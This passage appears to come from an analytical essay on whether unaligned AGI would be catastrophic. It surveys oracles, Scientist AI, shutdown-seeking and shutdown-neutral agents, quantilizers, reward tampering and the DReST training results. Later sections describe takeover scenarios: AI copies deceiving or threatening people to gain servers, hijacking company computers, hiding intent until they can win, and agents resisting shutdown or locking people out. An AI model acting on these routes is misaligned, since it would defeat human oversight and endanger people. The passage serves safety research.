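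Another worry is that a network might shift from "write this paper as a human would" to "write this paper in the best possible way", which could include taking over the world to make sure it finishes. But the network has to explain all its data, and no author in the data ever took over the world to finish a paper. A second worry is that it might come to believe it is a character in a story about a murderous superintelligence. It would then write what a human novelist would write, and novelists don't know how to take over the world. A third is that it might contain a planning routine for simulating people who plan. That routine would work out what a simulated person does next, and nothing would carry out its plans in the real world. Cohen and Hutter give a similar answer to a stranger argument, in which a predictor gives weight to the hypothesis that alien minds are broadcasting its data in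 order to mislead it later. They say a direct explanation of the data would always be simpler.

### Imperfect copies, many copies and further training

Real imitators make mistakes, and one mistake can put a system in a situation that the human it imitates would never have reached. To deal with this, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a mathematical imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the probability left over to ask the human what to do. If it is confident that a driver would brake at least 60 percent of the time and swerve at least 30 percent of the time, it brakes 60 percent of the time, swerves 30 percent and asks in the remaining 10 percent. Its questions quickly become rarer as it learns, and events that would be very unlikely with the human in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. The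 design depends on a human being there to answer, which is awkward for a system that works thousands of times faster than people.

Running many copies of an AI creates a separate problem. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that an AI that merely imitates human aims could still have superhuman abilities, because many instances of it can run at once and exchange information very quickly. Ordinary human self-preservation and moral failings would then be enough to make it dangerous. If a million copies each make 1,000 decisions a day and depart from human behaviour once in 100,000 decisions, that makes 10,000 departures a day. Most of these errors would be harmless if they were independent, but the copies share weights, so they may all make the same error in an unfamiliar situation.

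Companies also rarely stop at imitation. They train the predictor further with reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for behaviour to which the original predictor gives a low probability. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, say that all leading language models combine a predictor and reinforcement learning in this way. They show that the penalty is an unreliable safeguard when the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted person, which assigns probabilities to many possible explanations of the person's behaviour.

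However, a sensible predictor has to assign some probability to a person doing something new in a new situation. If it assigns an odd action a probability of one in 1,000, an agent that always takes that action incurs a one-off penalty of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which may be small compared with the reward from a long task. So the argument that imitators are safe doesn't apply to imitators that developers later train to get results. Cohen and Hutter agree, and contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which they consider a serious danger.

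### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes changing the training itself. He and his colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its pursuit of goals, and its "affordances", the range of things it can do. A Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have as little as possible of the other two. In the 2025 version, one part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. People could use it to speed up research, check what other AI systems propose to do, and help design a safe superintelligence.

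The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how developers might train the central part, the Predictor. Software first converts ordinary text into records of who said what. For example, "this drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer said in March that this drug is safe". Whether the drug is safe is a separate unknown, and the Predictor has to give it a probability because it helps explain what the manufacturer, the doctors and the patients said. The Predictor should learn why the manufacturer made the claim without picking up the manufacturer's motives, whereas an ordinary language model learns to write what a manufacturer would write.

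Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers score the Predictor's estimates against a fixed set of data and may not reward or select a version because of what happened after people used its answers. In the bank example, causing a predictable panic couldn't improve the Predictor's score, because the data used for scoring already existed. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, separate software would choose between them using rules that people can inspect.

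Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the probability of serious harm if the system answers with the probability if the system stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds exceeds a chosen limit. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their logarithm.) If answering raises the probability of harm from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the difference is about 2.3.

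The Predictor does the guarding as well, so the system is dangerous if the Predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on how likely training is to produce such a Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar scores on the training task, weighting each Predictor by how likely it was before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

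These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *R* or *C*. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in its answers to many separate questions, with a consistent cover story. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training steers the Predictor towards this rare pattern.

The second expectation is easier to doubt. To predict human schemers, the Predictor has to learn how scheming works. A single fault that connected this knowledge to its own answers could produce thousands of coordinated errors, so the coordination might not need thousands of coincidences. Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner agent could in principle arise in the Predictor's weights. They argue that it would either show up in the system's required written explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training would penalize.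 They admit that a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words, which these explanations would miss.

A good enough Scientist AI would meet mostly the same definitions of AGI as an oracle. But the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, so by itself it would presumably score at most 90 percent on Hendrycks's test. For this design, "unaligned" means that the Predictor has acquired a hidden aim and slants its answers to serve it.

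The design is unfinished. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the software that labels the text but gives no algorithm for it, and its safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting Predictors or agents built around one. In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says that its current research includes extending the system to agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component among several. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, while other safeguards would provide independent checks and operational controls.

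### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned the assumption that superintelligence would be a single system. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", in which developers would train many systems for bounded tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services would help to develop others. Together they could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, including most AI research, without any of them having plans for the world as a whole.

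A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are poisonous and a third to plan the trials, with staff deciding what to do between the steps. None of these services would be AGI by most definitions. The whole collection might meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence if it counts as one system, but whether it does is unclear, as it is for a million copies of an office worker.

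A service is unaligned if it does its task by the wrong measure. The service that predicts poisoning might approve drugs that harm pregnant women because it learned from records of healthy young men. That would be terrible, but people could find the fault and replace the service. The whole collection could be unaligned in a less obvious way, if each service does its job well but together they produce a result nobody wanted.

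Catastrophe could come from the way the services are coordinated. A person or program has to choose which services to use, pass results between them and notice when the plan isn't working. People slow everything down when they do this, but a program that does it over months with a large budget looks, together with its services, very much like an agent. A service that builds AI systems to order could also build an agent for any customer who asked.

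### From answers to agents

All these systems affect the world through the people who use them. Suppose a government asks for a plan to stop a pandemic and receives 10,000 pages of instructions, along with software to run the hospitals. If nobody can check the plan, following it is much like letting the system act. Even a system with no goals of its own could produce a plan that includes deceiving the public or disabling people who might interfere, if it searched for whatever plan was most likely to work. It is safer for people to write the plans and ask the system for their probable effects, because people then do the searching.

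Developers can also turn a predictor into an agent with very little code, such as the program described earlier that repeatedly queries it for the next action. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky's 2013 remark that if a system can work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, connecting its answers to something that carries them out creates a paperclip-seeking agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave much the same warning about Scientist AI, and said that preventing this conversion would require technical guardrails, security and law. Once a predictor has become part of an agent, the arguments about power-seeking apply to the combined system, whether or not they apply to the predictor alone.

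In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen explained why people would want to build agents rather than tools. Part of the reason is commercial, since a trading program that waits for a human to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. Branwen also argued that agents would be better at thinking, because thinking involves actions too. Unlike a system that passively receives its data, an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and which calculation deserves more time, and it can learn to make these choices well.

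Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that a Scientist AI estimate how much each possible experiment would teach us, so people could pick good experiments without training an agent to do so. Separate software could decide which questions to ask the Predictor, under rules that people had checked. This setup may do much of what Branwen thought only agents could do, but it doesn't help a company whose competitor has removed humans from the process.

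The incentives to build agents are also very large. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars. They write that companies and armed forces fear falling behind, that a few people would like AI to replace humanity, and that leading companies are already trying to build general agents. They see global coordination as the only way out of the race, and hope it will be easier if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits.

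### Ruthlessness and the limits of imitation

In February 2026, Steven Byrnes gave a different reason to doubt that harmless designs would be enough. Byrnes works on the safety of "brain-like" AGI, which learns by reinforcement and plans ahead. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that superintelligence will by default be willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever this pays, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

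Byrnes starts from the fact that impressive achievements need an explanation. An AI that founds a company and runs it for years can't be picking its actions at random. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The system may have goals and search for actions that achieve them, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do. Or it may copy people who already know what to do.

Systems of the first kind are ruthless by default, he says, because their methods select for whatever raises the score. "It's good if the human is happy" turns into a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He points to researchers who built such systems before language models became dominant and found that they exploited every loophole the programmers left. Humans learn by reinforcement too, but evolution gave most of us social instincts that restrain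 us, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent.

Byrnes agrees with Cohen and Hutter that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they copy mostly aren't. But he thinks imitation can't produce superintelligence. In his view, if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond human knowledge, and a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence first. Otherwise, somebody will add enough outcome-seeking to take language models further. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in both cases.

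To defend this, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. People invented writing, science and industry without outside help. To match them, the models would have to keep learning, so they would need a way to choose which of their new ideas to keep. Errors pile up if they keep whatever seems right. If they instead keep what works, they are learning from outcomes, and over the centuries this overrides whatever decency they learned from human text.

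One reader of the essay argued that humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans could too, and a model that can't is a poor imitator. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a man who knows no category theory, and the same man after a month of studying it, but not the process by which he learned it. Another reader suggested that developers could keep training a model's character for as long as the model keeps learning, so that character training's share of the total never shrinks to nothing. This reader also noted that people interpret new experiences in light of values they already have, and that learning from surprises is neither copying nor pursuing a goal.

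The point about character training is a good one, because Byrnes's conclusion requires developers to let the original values fade, and they may have the means and motive to prevent it. Scientist AI also fits poorly into his two categories, because it would search for theories that explain fixed data, not for actions that change the world. No one knows whether such a search could produce centuries of progress. It would need new observations, and the AI's earlier answers would have influenced some of the observations used in each new round of training.

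Byrnes's description of present systems is also open to dispute. He believes language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, but a reader observed that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of their training. If reinforcement learning now matters more than Byrnes thinks, his theory predicts that these models will become more ruthless, and researchers can test that prediction.

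### Which designs could be built, and would anyone stop there?

All four designs look possible in some form. People can use any question-answering system as an oracle, so a superintelligent oracle is possible if superintelligence is. Imitators with roughly human ability seem achievable, but superintelligence through imitation alone is doubtful unless large numbers of fast copies count as superintelligence. No known obstacle rules out a Scientist AI, though nobody has shown that one could match systems trained in the usual way. Bounded services need the least new technology, but it is unclear how far people could combine them without creating an agent.

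The designs differ more in safety. The label "oracle" is almost no evidence that a system is safe, because the system may have acquired goals in training. An accurate imitator of decent people is probably safe if it has ordinary abilities and developers don't train it further to get results. Scientist AI has the most careful safety argument, but the argument depends on untested assumptions. Services are safer than one large agent as long as people coordinate them. None of the designs is safe against someone determined to build an agent or a weapon.

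These designs probably won't be the only kind of advanced AI, because agents are so useful and a predictor is so easy to turn into one. Even LawZero, which exists to promote non-agentic AI, is working on agents that its Predictor would supervise.

An oracle that flatters its users, or an accurate imitator of a petty thief, is unaligned and could be an AGI by some definitions, but it has no evident reason to end the world. The claim that every unaligned AGI would end the world is therefore hard to defend unless "AGI" means an agent. These designs weaken the default claim only if they displace agents or help to control them. Scientist AI has the best chance of doing this as a guardrail, which can be useful even when many agents exist, provided that the agents' developers install it and the agents can't bypass it.

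## Agents designed with limited aims

An agent can have the wrong goal and still have little reason to interfere with people. Suppose a company tries to train a superintelligence to design bridges but accidentally produces one whose only final goal is to shut down. The system is unaligned because nobody intended it to have that goal. If it can reach an off switch, it will presumably use it, and the company will lose the money it spent on training.

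This agent is a counterexample to the claim that any unaligned AGI would end the world. An agent that wants only a high reward signal, or only to finish one small task, can still have a reason to take over, even though it looks just as harmless at first. This is because it can nearly always make its reward or its finished task a little more secure.

### An agent that wants to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building agents whose goal is to be shut down. An agent that shuts down at once is useless, so developers would put obstacles in its way and remove them once it has done some work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe once the agent finishes its tasks. As long as the agent can't break codes, its best route to the button is to do what people ask. If it learns to break codes,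 it opens the safe and shuts down, whereas an agent with another goal might use the same skill to rob a bank. Goldstein and Robinson call this "beneficial goal misalignment" because people don't share the agent's goal but can make use of it.

Shutdown is also much easier to define than human flourishing. Developers could define it as using less than a set amount of computing power, and train for it by rewarding the agent whenever it presses a shutdown button.

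The obstacles are the weak point, because an agent that can't open the safe may try to make people open it, and frightening them might work faster than serving them. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals but makes disturbing ones so that somebody will turn it off. They would respond by changing the incentives, perhaps with a "slow shutdown" that leaves the agent almost off, with too little computing power to keep manipulating anyone. Each failure ends in a shutdown, so people can learn from it and try again. That seems right for disturbing pictures, but a superintelligence might get a quicker response by poisoning a city's water. Goldstein and Robinson are open to the possibility that nobody could design a good enough environment for such a system.

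The agent might also learn a slightly different goal. If it values pressing the button rather than shutting down, it has a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. If it regards all its copies as itself, it may try to destroy the whole world to make sure none survives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a subtler failure, in which an agent that wants to shut down comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It may then stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

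Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to work out what a proof of safety would require. He would give the agent the primary goal of shutting down and a secondary goal of helping people, then put it inside two nested sandboxes (sealed computing environments) with the off switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability provides a way out. If developers fear manipulation, for instance, they could include puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating a real person, and let the solution open the inner sandbox. His informal proof needs four assumptions:

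- Developers have anticipated every dangerous ability, and a system gets out of the inner sandbox before it fully has one.
- Abilities grow gradually enough for developers to test such a system before they build a dangerous one.
- The system goes straight to the off switch.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

The last assumption is the least technical and may be the hardest to satisfy. A company whose expensive system has switched itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. Conitzer warns that the safeguard was pointless if people do this without first studying what happened.

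### An agent that wants only reward

One might expect an agent that cares only about its reward to tamper with the reward counter and then do nothing else. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why it would tamper. People send a reward to show that something about the world pleases them, and the agent has to infer what it is. Suppose a hospital's AI receives a high number whenever patients recover. Its experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that the goal is recovered patients and that the goal is the arrival of high numbers. The agent can test between them by changing the number while the patients stay ill. A high number then arrives, and no observation can ever refute the hypothesis that the number was the goal.

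An agent that cares about future rewards may do more than tamper with its reward counter, because people might repair the counter or cut the power. Suppose the agent receives one unit of reward a day, and each day there is a one in 10,000 chance that people stop it for good. It can expect about 10,000 days of reward, or 27 years. If it can reduce the daily chance to one in a million by locking people out, it can expect about a million days, a hundred times as much reward. More energy and better defences might increase that further. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude, subject to two assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

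So a reward-seeking superintelligence is a poor counterexample to the universal claim, at least if it plans far ahead. The argument is less informative about what training will produce, because it concerns an idealized agent that plans in order to get reward. A real system may instead pick up other goals that happened to earn reward in training.

### Shorter horizons

If the same agent cared only about today's reward, the risk of being stopped would lower its expected reward by just one ten-thousandth of a unit, and locking people out would hardly be worth the effort. Stuart Russell, author of *Human Compatible*, summed up the case for self-preservation as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". David Dalrymple answered in the title of a 2022 post that you can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow.

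An agent whose goals cover only today will be bad at work that takes months. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is meant to get around this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. For example, a laboratory AI might ask for administrator access on Monday and use it on Friday to inflate its test results. Ordinary training would reinforce Monday's request because Friday's score was high, even if nobody understood what the request was for. Under MONA, the request earns credit only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement, made on Monday, of whether it looks like a sensible step.

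The foresight therefore comes from the overseer. Training no longer reinforces a trick spread over several steps unless the overseer approves of each step, but it also can't reinforce a good plan whose early steps make no sense to the overseer. People may want a superintelligence for exactly that kind of plan. The system can still cheat within a single step or learn to flatter the overseer, and training one step at a time doesn't guarantee that its aims will extend only one step ahead. Cohen and colleagues list myopia among several recent remedies for reward tampering and have concerns about all of them.

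### A small task that is never quite finished

Goldstein and Robinson explain why an agent that wants only to make a thousand paperclips might not stop after making them. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, never assigns zero probability to anything that could happen, and values only having made at least a thousand paperclips. After making a thousand, it can't be quite sure that it has, because it may have miscounted. Making a million might raise its confidence to 99.999 percent, and it could then build better counting machines to raise it further. Goldstein and Robinson call this "entrenchment", and they expect it to drain resources until the agent is competing with humanity.

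Setting a fixed quantity in the goal helps a little. An agent whose goal is to make exactly a thousand paperclips has no reason to make more, though it can keep recounting them to be more certain of the total. A deadline helps more, unless the agent is unsure of the date.

The agent that wants to shut down mostly avoids this problem because it can't do anything more once it succeeds. Goldstein and Robinson add, following Descartes, that a thinking agent can be certain that it exists, so it can't wrongly believe that it has already shut down. It might still want to disempower people first, in case a failed attempt left it unable to try again. But a fight with humanity could also go wrong, and they think pressing the shutdown button would be more reliable.

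The paperclip agent is dangerous because it maximizes the probability of success, however small the task. A "satisficer", an agent that accepts any plan that meets a fixed standard, could be safer, but its definition doesn't guarantee this. If the standard is 99 percent confidence, the agent can make its paperclips, check them once and stop. It can also take over the world to protect the paperclips, or build a maximizer to do the job, because those plans meet the standard too. And if people object to the task, as they might if it involved a few trillion paperclips, there may be no plan that meets the standard and leaves them able to interfere.

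### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, published a more exact way to limit how hard an agent tries, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, each weighted by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps only the top fraction *q* (the top 10 percent if *q* = 0.1), and picks at random from those, in their original proportions. With *q* = 1, it keeps every action and only imitates, as *When to use quantilization* notes. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that chooses the best action in the distribution.

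If the quantilizer throws away the bottom 90 percent, each remaining action becomes at most ten times as likely as it was before. In general, if D(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and Q(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it,

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*.

Multiplying both sides by each action's harm and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful and the utility function leaves out things people care about. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same kind of limit on harm does better.

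Suppose one plan in a million in the trusted distribution is catastrophic. The chance that the quantilizer picks a catastrophic plan is then at most one in 100,000 with *q* = 0.1, and at most one in 10,000 with *q* = 0.01. With *q* equal to one in a million, the upper limit is 1, so there is no guarantee of safety. If the catastrophic plan scores highest, the quantilizer picks it every time.

This makes it hard to get superhuman results safely. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does about as well as taking the best of ten plans from a trusted person. If curing a disease requires a plan that the trusted person would come up with once in a billion tries, *q* has to be around one in a billion. The guarantee is then useful only if catastrophic plans are much rarer than that in the trusted distribution, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this.

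Many small risks also add up. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one within 100 days if the risks are independent. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on how people specify the trusted distribution.

Taylor's design has an answer to the worry about unlimited successors. If handing a decision over to a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it. This works if the distribution describes doctors or architects, but less well if it describes AI engineers, who routinely build strong optimizers. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* objects more broadly that seemingly mild optimizers often prefer to build, or turn themselves into, optimizers that aren't mild. Developers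 could try to make a system want to stay mild, but Bensinger considers this an unusually difficult value to instil because mildness interferes with everything else the system is trying to do.

### The shutdown problem

Another approach is to ensure that an agent can be shut down, without limiting its goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the challenge as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that wants to shut down fails the second requirement because it has a reason to cause the button press. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when doing so hinders their other goals.

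One of these conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A factory agent might be exactly indifferent between making 50 chairs before it shuts down tonight and making 80 before it shuts down next week. If the second outcome improves to 81 chairs, the agent prefers it and has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button tonight. If the first improves to 51 instead, the agent has a reason to get someone to press it. Stuart Armstrong and others have proposed adding a correction to the agent's utility function that restores this indifference whenever it is lost. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train an agent to weigh outcomes this precisely than to train one that simply wants to shut down.

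*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind the problem need more defence before they can support claims about existential risk. This seems fair, since resistance to shutdown can be mild, and a theorem about what agents will "often" try doesn't show how far they would go. The safeguards also have drawbacks, and knowing where the resistance comes from and how strong it is makes it easier to judge whether they are worthwhile.

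### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. Someone torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist may have no preference, and free parking at the hospital won't settle it. If they were exactly indifferent, the parking would decide the matter. Thornley wants an agent to lack a preference in this way between lives of different lengths, while still having preferences between lives of the same length. He calls this "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. The factory agent would choose at random between shutdown tonight and shutdown next week, then make as many chairs as it could in that time.

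Real actions mostly change the probability of shutdown, so the agent also needs a way to compare gambles. An ordinary agent ranks an option X by its expected utility,

Σ P(*l* | X) × *u*(X | *l*),

where *l* is the length of its life, P(*l* | X) is the probability of that length if it chooses X, and *u*(X | *l*) is how well it does if its life has that length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, explain that POST and some further conditions together imply a ranking with the probabilities left out:

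Σ *u*(X | *l*).

When its options all leave the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

Suppose the factory agent has a 90 percent chance of shutting down tonight with 50 chairs made and a 10 percent chance of lasting until next week and making 80, if it leaves the button alone. If it stops work to jam the button, it makes five fewer chairs either way, but its chance of lasting until next week rises to 90 percent. An ordinary agent that values only chairs expects 53 if it leaves the button alone and 72 if it jams it, so it chooses to jam it. Thornley's agent adds the two possible outputs without weighting them by probability. It gets 50 + 80 = 130 for leaving the button alone and 45 + 75 = 120 for jamming it, so it leaves the button alone.

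The agent refuses only to make sacrifices for a later shutdown. It would still jam the button if doing so somehow led to more chairs for every length of life. In a reply posted with an updated version of the research, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that these agents would also create subagents if doing so looked good enough for every possible length of life. He adds that exact copies would be neutral about shutdown too, that making a capable successor without this neutrality would probably require a difficult training process, and that the agent wouldn't make sacrifices to keep the attempt secret. People would therefore probably notice. But grabbing money or computers might also help an agent whatever the length of its life, so the proposal protects people only if they see what is happening and use the off switch in time.

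### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train for this, called "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories" (DReST). The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and it earns less for a length of life that it has already chosen often. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

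λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how many earlier rounds had the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the total value of the coins the agent could have collected in a life of that length. Dividing by *m* means the agent doesn't earn more for a long life just because it offers more coins.

With λ = 0.9 and two possible lifespans, an agent that has chosen the long one ten times in a row gets 0.59 times the usual reward for choosing it again and 1.69 times for switching to the short one. The agent can't alternate on purpose because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose a lifespan at random and then collect as much as possible.

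The 2024 experiments used simple agents in a single grid, whereas Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids of up to five squares by five, with walls, coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They then tested the networks on 200 grids based on new designs. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length of time before shutdown, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. DReST agents scored about 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another. DReST agents collected about 74 percent of the coin value available in the time they had chosen, compared with 67 and 64 percent for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected DReST agents to collect more, and suspect that the randomness kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

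The updated experiments used two language models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training questions offered a good and a bad short life and a good and a bad long one. After training, both models split almost evenly between the two good options on new tasks. A harder test used 500 questions of an unfamiliar kind, which let a model accept a worse result for every length of life in return for a better chance of a long one. Accepting always raised the expected score. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that training cut the average probability of accepting from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. The share of questions on which accepting was the most likely answer fell from more than half for each model to less than 1 percent for Qwen and zero for Llama. In an earlier test by Cullen and colleagues, a smaller Llama model chose to influence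 a human overseer in 47 percent of cases when trained with DReST and 91 percent when trained with an ordinary reward.

This is encouraging evidence that the training carries over to new situations, but the models were small and only answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary scores. The theory also describes agents that never give anything up to delay shutdown. A system with a 30 percent chance of trying to do so at each of ten independent opportunities would have a 97 percent chance of trying at least once. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved the result for every length of life, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule than neutrality.

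### Does a limited agent still count as unaligned?

A defender of the universal claim can object that these designs work only if developers manage to install the limit, which is already a success at alignment. This objection is good against agents that people limit on purpose. If developers try to build an agent whose goal is to shut down and they succeed, the agent has the goal they intended. Thornley's agents are a mixed case, because Cullen and colleagues present neutrality as a backstop in case training gives an agent bad preferences about everything else. Such an agent would be aligned about the off switch but possibly about nothing else.

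But the failed bridge designer got its goal of shutting down by accident, and nobody aligned it. To exclude it, a defender of the universal claim would have to count a system as unaligned only if it has no trait that would keep it from ending the world. The claim would then be true by definition and would give no information about which systems have such a trait.

Lucky accidents barely weaken the default claim, because companies won't keep the results. A system that switches itself off earns no money, so its developers will probably retrain it until they get one that stays on. Commercial pressure also works against limits that developers choose deliberately. Goldstein and Robinson call the lost usefulness a "safety tax" and warn that some firms will avoid it. They suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test the development process, then deploying agents with other goals. This avoids the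 tax, but the deployed agents lack the tripwire.

Limited aims would be a serious answer to the default claim if they were much easier to install than human values. Thornley thinks neutrality may be easier, because developers can readily observe how long an agent ran and so can reward neutrality accurately, and because a simple rule seems more likely to hold in unfamiliar situations. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that making an agent reliably neutral could be as hard as aligning it with human preferences. They plan to compare how well neutrality and alternative safeguards hold outside the situations used in training. If neutrality does much better, developers could get most of an AGI's values wrong and still be able to switch it off.

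## Whether an unaligned AGI could overpower humanity

Whether an unaligned AGI could stop people from switching it off, and then overpower them, depends heavily on what "AGI" means. A system that outperforms one expert would still have to contend with everyone else and all the AI systems working for them, whereas an overwhelming superintelligence could defeat them almost by definition.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein sort AI systems by how they would fare in a conflict with humanity. People can reliably control a low-power system, however much its interests conflict with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping control but would run a serious risk in an all-out conflict. Salib and Goldstein expect AI of roughly human ability to have moderate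 power, and they think that range is very wide.

Because people's defences affect the result, nobody can assign these grades by testing the AI alone. The number of copies matters too.

### Three hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He sets aside motive and asks whether AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities would succeed if, "for some weird reason", they cooperated to overthrow us.

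His argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing human-level AI would need. Training such a system might take 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers), and running one copy might take 10^14 operations per second. The computing that went into training could therefore run copies for

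10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. If training took a year, the same computers could then run 300 million copies for the next year. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, which might bring their number into the billions.

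Karnofsky treats the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast. If running a copy took 100 times as much computing as he assumes, there would be only 3 million copies, about the number of people in the US armed forces. He says the report's central estimates would give more than 300 million copies, though for a later date.

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to unplug servers would make things harder for the AIs, which would need a "headquarters" where nobody could shut them down. They might recruit people to rent buildings and servers for them, using deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. They might also take over a company's servers while appearing to still do the company's work. He expects the AIs to behave well most of the time, as people do before a revolution, and to act together once they have a real chance of winning. A few might get caught stealing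 or lying before then, but he doubts that this would make the world stop using AI.

Keeping the number of copies small might not be enough either. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world where most computers are running other things as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In such a world, one escaped AI could break into some of those computers, make a few copies of itself and earn the money to rent more.

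Breaking into computers, one of the steps Karnofsky described, looks easier for an AI now than when he wrote. Salib and Goldstein recount that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Defenders can use such a model to find the flaws first, but they still have to fix them, which can take years. Researchers knew in 1996 about weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems were still using MD5 in 2020.

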